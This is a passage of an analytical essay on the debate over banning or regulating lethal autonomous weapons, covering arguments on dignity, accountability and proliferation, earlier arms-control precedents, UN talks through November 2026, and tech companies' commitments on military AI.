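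Zając has a stronger reply to a related argument by Purves, Duncan and Strawser, who compared an autonomous weapon to a sociopath who follows every rule of war without caring about any of them. Most people would not want him in the army. Zając answers that people object to the sociopath because they expect him to break the rules eventually, and that if he never did, nobody would tell him to stop defending his country. He replies similarly to Docherty's view that anyone who takes a life must first understand its value. He argues that very few soldiers in history can have met that standard, and that enemies have a right to be treated in a certain way but no right to have soldiers think in a certain way.

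Zając grants that machines would lack mercy. During the Confederate retreat in 1865, General Grant could have shelled troops who were crowding across a bridge, but he didn't have the heart to. His own men then had to fight the troops he had spared, in a week of some of the war's most desperate fighting. Zając concludes that such mercy does too much harm to justify a global ban.

Walsh's other moral argument is that people accept war partly because those who fight risk their own lives. However, a drone pilot on another continent also risks very little. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of "The Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, disputes all arguments of this kind, which object to the weapon because it isn't human.

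Even allies of the Campaign have doubts about the argument from dignity. Sharkey supports a ban and thinks the weapons violate human dignity, but notes that people disagree about what dignity means and that many other weapons violate it too. Sharkey is most convinced by the argument that the machines can't tell whom they may attack.

### Accountability

Asaro says that in civil life, someone will always be legally liable for harm. If your dog bites a neighbour, the neighbour has to show that you trained it to attack or failed to train it properly. If your tiger escapes and hurts someone, you are liable however careful you were. This rule is called strict liability. Asaro asks which rule should apply to robots. Strict liability would compensate every victim but might discourage companies from building robots. Carmakers seemed able to afford it, and he says Volvo's president had accepted it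 for the company's self-driving cars. A firm that sold household robots to run errands might not be able to.

Either rule gives engineers a financial reason to prevent accidents. That reason is much weaker in war, because an army that bombs the wrong building doesn't pay to replace it, and the owner generally can't sue. Governments can sue manufacturers, but Asaro says these cases are usually about the contract rather than the harm, and most have failed.

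Autonomous weapons also create a problem for criminal law. Suppose one destroys a village and kills all the civilians in it. If soldiers had done this, prosecutors could look for the order and for soldiers willing to testify about it. But the order to the weapon might have been only to search the valley for enemy fighters. Perhaps the commander suspected what would happen and chose the weapon for that reason, but an honest commander could have given the same order. Asaro says prosecutors would have to prove intention, which is usually the hardest part of a war crimes trial. So when Conn asks whether autonomous weapons increase the risk of war crimes, Asaro answers both yes and no. The crimes become easier to commit and harder to prosecute, so convictions could fall even if more crimes are committed.

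Quillette's *In Defence of Combat Robots* (2018) replies that responsibility can rest with the person who approves the weapon's configuration, or with the unit's commander, who would answer for robots as for human troops. The comparison with troops is attractive because the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, makes military commanders liable for crimes by their forces that they should have known about and failed to prevent. Prosecutors would find that much easier to prove than intention. However, the rule applies only when a subordinate has committed a crime, and a machine can't commit one, so states or courts would have to extend the rule.

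Prosecutors could instead charge the commander with the attack itself. This may be less difficult than Asaro suggests, because the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted in the Galić case that recklessness can be enough for the crime of attacking civilians. Sending a poorly tested weapon into a populated valley for eight hours might well be reckless. But if the commander relied in good faith on a weapon that had passed its tests, that would not be reckless and nobody would be guilty of a crime, as is already the case when a guided missile malfunctions.

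States also bear responsibility for what their armed forces do, whatever any individual intended. Asaro acknowledged this in the Carnegie Council interview, but said a state could plausibly deny having known that the weapon would commit a massacre. The state would still owe compensation for an unlawful attack, but the villagers would usually need their own government to press the claim, and it may have just lost the war. So the accountability gap is narrower than Asaro describes, and it mostly protects commanders who can say they didn't know. A rule against using weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate, like the one in the 2026 draft, would narrow it further, because using a weapon without knowing its effects would itself break the rule.

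### Cheap weapons and hidden attackers

Walsh thinks people talk too little about how destabilising these weapons would be. They would be cheap and fairly easy to get, so small countries, rogue states and perhaps terrorists would have them as well as the superpowers. He had recently told an audience in South Korea that autonomous weapons would make their country even less safe. North Korea had gone to great lengths to get nuclear weapons, and autonomous weapons would be much easier for it to get. If it attacked with them and the South couldn't defend itself adequately, the fighting could escalate into a nuclear war. The victims might not know who had attacked them, because there would be no radio signal to trace and they couldn't tell who had launched a captured weapon by opening it.

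Wars since 2018 have proved him right about cost. In Ukraine, drones that cost a few hundred dollars have destroyed armoured vehicles worth millions. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled 117 drones into Russia in lorries to attack bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. But people piloted most of these drones, so small drones were cheap and dangerous before they were autonomous. Autonomy removes the need for pilots. A thousand piloted drones attacking at once need roughly a thousand pilots, whereas a handful of people could launch a thousand drones that find their own targets. For this reason Asaro thinks autonomous weapons could become a new kind of weapon of mass destruction.

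The evidence on whether attackers can stay hidden is mixed. In September 2019, drones and cruise missiles hit two Saudi oil facilities. The Houthi movement in Yemen claimed the attack, the United States and Saudi Arabia blamed Iran, and Iran denied it. The wreckage revealed more than Walsh had expected, and within months a UN panel concluded that the Houthis had not carried out the attack, but Iran continued to deny responsibility. As far as anyone knows, these weapons flew to targets that people had chosen beforehand, so a ban on autonomous weapons would not have prevented this kind of deniable attack.

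Five North Korean drones crossed into South Korea in December 2022, and the South failed to shoot any down. In October 2024 the North accused the South of flying drones over Pyongyang. The South Korean military would not confirm or deny it, and prosecutors in Seoul later charged the former president, Yoon Suk Yeol, over the flights. Neither incident led to fighting, but this is only weak evidence against Walsh because the drones carried no weapons.

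The Korean border is also one of the places where Arkin would allow armed robots, presumably because so few civilians enter the demilitarised zone that a robot would be unlikely to mistake one for a soldier. Asaro worries that two automated border systems could accidentally fire on each other and start a war that neither government had chosen. Both could be right, because a weapon that complies with humanitarian law may still be too dangerous to put on that border if it could start a war by accident.

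### The Martens clause and public opinion

Docherty tells Conn that she is about to publish a report on the Martens clause, which dates from the 1899 Hague peace conference and reappears in the Geneva Conventions and other treaties. In cases that no treaty covers, the clause protects people under the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. Docherty argues that autonomous weapons raise concerns under both.

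On humanity, Human Rights Watch argues that machines lack the compassion that leads people to treat each other humanely and the judgement people use to limit the harm they do. This argument mostly gives the competence and dignity arguments a legal basis, so Arkin's and Zając's objections apply here too. Lawyers also disagree about whether the clause alone can prohibit a weapon or only helps to interpret other rules.

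On public conscience, Docherty points to growing opposition among governments, faith leaders, scientists and technology companies. Campaigners also cite polls. Wareham told a scientific meeting that 61 percent of adults polled in 26 countries opposed such weapons, up from 56 percent two years earlier (Intagliata, *Should Robots Have a License to Kill?*). The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots commissioned the 61 percent poll from the research firm Ipsos. In a Dynata poll that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2026, 94 percent of British respondents supported an international treaty to control the use of AI weapons, with similar results in France and Germany (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

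Campaigners paid for both polls, but that doesn't make the results wrong, and a majority across 26 countries is hard to dismiss. The polls asked different questions, though, so the figures don't show opposition rising from 61 to 94 percent. Someone who wants armies to have autonomous weapons under strict rules could also support a treaty to control their use.

It is also doubtful that a quick answer to a pollster is a dictate of conscience. Michael Horowitz found in *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016) that Americans became more willing to accept autonomous weapons when told that the weapons would protect American troops or that other countries were developing them.

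## Whether a ban could be agreed and would hold

Governments, like the Americans in Horowitz's survey, care about which weapons other countries are developing. A country that gives up a weapon takes a risk if its rivals might not do the same. Scharre points out that countries have armies because they don't trust each other.

### Why ban them first

In the Future of Life Institute episode, Docherty wants states to ban the development, production and use of autonomous weapons before anyone has them. She says allowing them only in certain circumstances would not work, because once the weapons are in arsenals, dictators and rogue groups will get hold of them and use them unlawfully. She thinks people who prefer regulation assume that users will follow all the rules. She says a ban also creates a stigma that influences even countries that never join the treaty. She cites the precautionary principle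 in response to people who would rather wait and see how the technology develops. Under that principle, scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay action when there is a significant risk of harm to the public.

Her point about rogue users only works if the ban stops the weapons from existing, because a dictator who ignores limits on use would also ignore a ban on use. Treaties can help keep nuclear weapons from being built because enriched uranium is hard to make. Walsh tells Conn that this is harder for autonomous weapons, because the algorithms that let a driverless car recognise and avoid a pedestrian are nearly the same as those that would let a drone track and kill one. He does not want to ban the algorithms, and he expects a treaty to do no more damage to AI than the chemical weapons ban did to chemistry. But if the algorithms stay legal, anyone who wants to build an autonomous weapon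 will be able to get its main component.

The precautionary principle also supports a ban less clearly than Docherty suggests. If Arkin is right that robots might eventually kill fewer civilians than soldiers do, a permanent ban could harm the public too.

Armed forces began deploying autonomous weapons before any treaty banned them. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), a paper by the coalition that Wareham used to coordinate, says that they are now doing so in Ukraine and elsewhere. According to KSL's *'Killer robot' talks at UN continues as regulation lags*, the Future of Life Institute has tracked about 200 such systems across Ukraine, the Middle East and Africa. They include the Veter, a Russian attack drone that can find and attack targets by itself. Russia has sent about 3,000 of these drones to Ukraine, though their ability to attack by themselves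 does not show how often they do it. A ban agreed now would have to take weapons away from armies that already own them, which Docherty had warned would be much harder than banning them in advance.

### What made earlier bans last

For his book, Scharre listed every attempt he could find to control a weapon, going back to ancient Indian rules against poisoned and barbed arrows. He found enough successes and failures to support any conclusion, so he looked for conditions that make a ban more likely to last, building on work by Crootof and Sean Welsh. It helps if everyone can tell exactly what is forbidden, if the weapon's military value is low compared with how horrible people find it, and if only a few countries have to agree. He thinks the balance of value and horror explains why most countries gave up chemical weapons but the nuclear powers kept their bombs, which are far more terrible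 but seem far more useful.

He thinks it matters much less whether a ban is legally binding. Countries have broken binding treaties in wartime and have sometimes held back without any written agreement. In the First World War, for example, armies seem to have shown some restraint over sawback bayonets.

Scharre's main example of a clear line is poison gas. The European powers went into the Second World War with tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas but did not use it on the battlefield against each other. He contrasts this with the bombing of cities. Hitler at first ordered his air force to attack only military targets in Britain because he feared retaliation. Then a German bomber strayed off course at night and hit central London, Churchill had Berlin bombed in return, and Hitler announced the Blitz. Scharre suspects that a rule allowing gas against soldiers but not against civilians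 would have collapsed in the same way.

The clarity of the rule probably explains less than he suggests. German aircraft had already bombed Warsaw and Rotterdam, so the restraint over cities applied only between enemies that could hit back. Likewise, Italy had used gas in Ethiopia and Japan used it in China, against people who could not reply in kind. But the example is also a problem for Docherty, because Hitler and Stalin both had large stocks of a horrible weapon and a limit on its use still held between them.

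Fear of retaliation protects a ban only if the victims can tell that someone has broken it. Mustard gas leaves recognizable blisters, but a drone strike looks the same whether a pilot or software picked the target, which is why Scharre could not be sure what had happened to the bus in Nagorno-Karabakh. An army that suspected its enemy of cheating might stop observing the ban, and an enemy that was complying would find it hard to prove that it was.

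Docherty's main precedent is the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which she says arose from similar worries about ethics and an arms race. The ban has held, and it has not hindered civilian lasers. But it meets Scharre's conditions unusually well. It covers only lasers designed to blind people permanently, so armies can still use laser range-finders, even if one blinds somebody by accident. Armies also gave up little, because they have plenty of other ways to stop an enemy soldier.

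A ban based on the 2026 characterisation of autonomous weapons would make armies give up much more, because it would cover weapons based on what they can do, regardless of what they were designed for.

Anti-personnel landmines are a harder test because armies had used and valued them for decades. Scharre counts the 1997 treaty banning them as largely successful. The treaty also supports what Docherty says about stigma, because the United States never joined but used almost no anti-personnel mines for three decades after the 1991 Gulf War.

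In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the mine ban treaty. Each borders Russia, which had never joined and had laid mines across much of Ukraine. Ukraine, a member, announced that it was suspending its obligations, although the treaty does not provide for suspension and does not let a country at war leave until the war is over. These countries were democracies, not the dictators and rogue groups Docherty had worried about, and Finland had spent years destroying about a million mines. The ban has not collapsed, since about 160 states remain in the treaty, but it has failed among the members that most expect to fight a country outside it.

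Scharre had a different doubt about following the landmine campaigners' example. They could point to people being maimed by mines every day, but the harm from autonomous weapons was still hypothetical in 2018. When he told someone at CNN about the pledge, he had to explain that some AI scientists had promised not to build killer robots. He also said that great powers drove most earlier attempts at arms control, usually because they feared a rival's advantage. Conn put this to Docherty, who replied that a treaty can have both humanitarian and security motives.

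A ban on all autonomous weapons fits Scharre's conditions poorly. Nobody has found an obvious line between a missile that searches for a minute and one that searches for eight hours. The fighting in Ukraine has shown how much armies gain from drones that keep working when the enemy jams them. Because the drones are cheap, dozens of countries would have to agree.

### From a ban to two tiers

In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended a narrower ban, on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For other autonomous weapons, states would limit the targets, how long and how widely the weapons may search, and where armies may use them. States would also require people to supervise these weapons and be able to step in. Diplomats call this combination of prohibitions and restrictions the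 two-tier approach. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for much the same two prohibitions in November 2026.

This was not much of a retreat for the campaigners, because Wareham had told Conn that the Campaign's aim could be put either as a ban on fully autonomous weapons or as a duty to keep meaningful human control. A duty of control needs detailed rules for the weapons that remain lawful. *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020), which Docherty wrote for Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic, proposed a treaty with a general duty of human control, prohibitions on some weapons and positive obligations for others. Human Rights Watch (2026) welcomed the same structure in the expert group's January 2026 draft, but wanted stronger prohibitions because the draft's mostly repeated humanitarian law.

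Moyes moved in the same direction in his papers for Article 36 from 2019 onwards. He developed a scheme that would prohibit systems that target people and systems that nobody can meaningfully control, and set obligations for all others. The scheme follows fairly directly from his earlier remark to Conn that commanders need to understand where and when a weapon will use force.

Scharre came closer to the campaigners' position than the episode suggests. With Walsh, Arkin and four others, he co-wrote *A Path Towards Reasonable Autonomous Weapons Regulation* (2019), which proposed a five-year, renewable moratorium on autonomous weapons that target people, possibly with exceptions. In *The Perilous Coming Age of AI Warfare* (2024), he still thought a comprehensive ban unlikely, but suggested narrower rules, including a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a commitment to keep humans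 in control of nuclear weapons.

A ban on targeting people is clearer than a ban on autonomy, because no one has to decide how long a weapon may search for targets on its own. It is less certain whether armies would give up much by accepting a ban on targeting people. Drones in Ukraine regularly hunt individual soldiers, and an army short of pilots would have an obvious reason to automate this.

The second-tier restrictions are less likely to hold. In the episode, Scharre agrees with campaigners who reject a "partition treaty", which would allow autonomous weapons only outside populated areas, because he doesn't expect it to hold in combat. The Red Cross's limits on where armies may use the weapons are similar to such a rule. Docherty's complaint that regulation relies on users to follow the rules also applies to these limits, though she now supports regulating some of the weapons.

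### The talks after August 2018

Moyes told Conn that he expected the August 2018 meeting to be mostly about procedure, meaning the chair's report and the mandate for future work. He was about half right, because delegates also discussed substance, including the human role. They agreed on ten guiding principles and added an eleventh in 2019. But they could not agree on a proposal by Austria, Brazil and Chile for a mandate to negotiate a treaty, and the 2021 Review Conference did not produce such a mandate either.

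Scharre thought it was a mistake to start by debating whether to have a treaty, because governments that did not want to sign one took fixed positions before they knew what they were opposing. He would have left "what kind of piece of paper we write it down on" until last.

In 2023 states more or less adopted his order of business. They asked the expert group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. The group met for 30 days over three years, about as many as Scharre had counted in the five years before the episode. It agreed on a text in September 2026.

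Supporters of a treaty had also gone to the UN General Assembly, where no single country can block a vote. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, adopted a resolution by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, in November 2025 (Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025)). In October 2026 the vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions (Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). Edwards also reports that Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries as supporters of a legally binding instrument.

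The 26 countries counted in 2018 had called for a ban, so neither 163 nor 130 is comparable with that figure. The 2025 resolution asked the Geneva group to finish its work with a view to future negotiations, and a government could vote for that without having decided what the negotiations should produce. A government that supports a binding instrument may want it only to restrict the weapons, not ban them.

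### What Russia and the United States say

Russia voted against the General Assembly's resolution in 2024, explaining in the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024) that humanitarian law already applies fully to these weapons and needs no adaptation. Russia said the weapons can be more effective than human operators and make errors less likely, and it opposed "artificial prohibitions" and deadlines. It also denied that the principles of humanity and public conscience are enough to justify restricting a weapon, which in effect rejects Docherty's argument from the Martens clause.

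At the United Nations preparatory meeting in September 2026, Russia accepted that human control is important for obeying the law, but said each state should decide what form that control takes. A treaty on those terms would require very little of states. The day before, Russia had complained that campaigners and some governments use humanitarian concerns, "very often invented ones", as grounds for banning weapons (United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (2026)).

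The United States has put more weight on practical difficulties. A State Department spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2023) that treaty negotiations were likely to fail because countries' understandings and purposes differed so fundamentally, and that countries should instead clarify how existing law already restricts the weapons. This objection lost some of its force in September 2026, when the American delegation praised the group for agreeing on a characterisation and making progress on human control. The delegation gave no explicit reason against a treaty at that meeting. It asked for a mandate of several years, with more sessions and specialised subgroups, to work out how existing rules apply.

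Two outside scholars put the American position more bluntly in the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). They say the United States argues that a fixed standard of control would hamper its forces against enemies who face no such constraints. In March 2026 its delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. The same concern about enemies could equally lead a government to want a treaty that binds everyone, but only if it expects its enemies to comply.

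### November 2026

The agreement in September had required concessions. Brazil said the final report had lost earlier references to reliability, predictability and traceability, and no longer acknowledged that the law already prohibits weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute. France and Spain said the report kept the two-tier approach, while Cuba regretted that it did not. The disagreement is understandable, because the report still had both prohibitions and regulations, but the prohibitions were weaker.

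The Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. A clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how most of this was lost. By Thursday evening delegates had proposed "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday night the "protocol" became an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two on Saturday morning the text still included "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and they were gone by half past three.

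In the end, states agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The experts have until 2028 to do so, according to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). States left open whether the instrument will be legally binding, and any of them can block it.

Scharre's order of business therefore partly worked. It produced a text that Russia and the United States could accept, which the earlier talks had never achieved on this scale. But governments that feared a treaty weakened the text beforehand because they knew it might become one, and the argument over whether to have a treaty resumed at the end.

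Løvold concludes that states that want binding rules will have to make them outside the CCW. Supporters of a landmine ban did so after the CCW merely tightened its restrictions on mines in 1996, agreeing on their own treaty the next year. In 2018, Moyes hoped to build the kind of partnership between sympathetic governments and campaigners that this would require.

But even some supporters of new law are reluctant to leave the current forum. South Africa, which wanted a negotiating mandate, warned in September against splitting the discussion between forums. Singapore said a treaty would hardly be effective if the countries best able to build the weapons stayed out. Docherty would answer that stigma affects those countries anyway, and India's request that states avoid stigmatising the technology suggests that at least one military power takes stigma seriously. But stigma did not reassure Russia's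 neighbours about landmines, and they would probably want to know what Russia's drones can do before giving up their own.

### Company promises

Until governments make law, some of the restraint depends on companies, and Wareham and Asaro welcomed signs of it in 2018. Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to pick out objects in drone footage. Asaro thought this fairly harmless in itself, but also the first step towards drones that choose their own targets. He noted that the Pentagon needed Google because it could not match the salaries AI researchers earned elsewhere. After more than 4,000 Google employees and almost 1,200 academics signed letters of protest, Google said it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors. Google remained free to change its principles, and in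 February 2025 it dropped its list of uses it would not pursue, including weapons. A year later Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, tried to write limits on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance into its dealings with the Pentagon. The Pentagon insisted on "any lawful use", according to the Lieber Institute's article. Anthropic kept to its limits, and the Pentagon turned to a competitor, OpenAI, reaching an agreement that referred to existing policy on human control. The government also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company sued.
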